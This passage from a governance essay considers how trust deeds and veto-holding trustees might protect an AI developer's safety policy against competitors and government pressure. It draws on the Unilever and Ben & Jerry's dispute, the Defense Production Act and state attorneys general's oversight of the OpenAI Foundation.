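A trust deed could make trustees accountable to someone other than investors by letting an independent enforcer ask a court to remove a trustee who acts outside the trust's purpose. It could also forbid trustees to accept anything in return for their consent except changes to the proposal. That rule would have barred a bargain like Unilever's payments to groups chosen by the chair, which Fried and Reiter describe as the result of hold-up.

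None of these terms deals with the problem of competitors. If one company's trust blocks a dangerous but profitable product, a company without such a trust may release something similar, in which case the veto protects the public only from the first company's version.

### Pressure from governments

A class of shares gives its holder rights against the company but doesn't bind governments. When Ben & Jerry's made its announcement, more than thirty American states had laws against dealing with companies that boycott Israel. Israel's competition authority investigated and told Unilever in 2022 that the board's decision appeared to breach the conditions on which the authority had approved the 2000 takeover. The states and the authority put pressure on Unilever without needing a vote at Ben & Jerry's, and Unilever then bypassed the board.

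An AI company could face similar pressure to loosen its safety policy. A government that wants a model without some of its restrictions can pass a law, which overrides the company's charter. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to give priority to certain orders for national defence. It is unclear whether the president could use that power to make a developer supply a model without its usual safeguards. A government can also put pressure on a company without ordering anything, by threatening to cancel contracts or delay permits.

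A veto helps the company somewhat against an informal threat, because the directors can truthfully say that they cannot agree alone. The official then has to persuade the trustees, who have no contracts to lose. But the trustees would know that the company could lose its largest customer if they refused, and the government could still make its request a legal order.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can act if the OpenAI Foundation neglects its safety mission. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will, resources or political strength to do so effectively, and few others could act if they don't.
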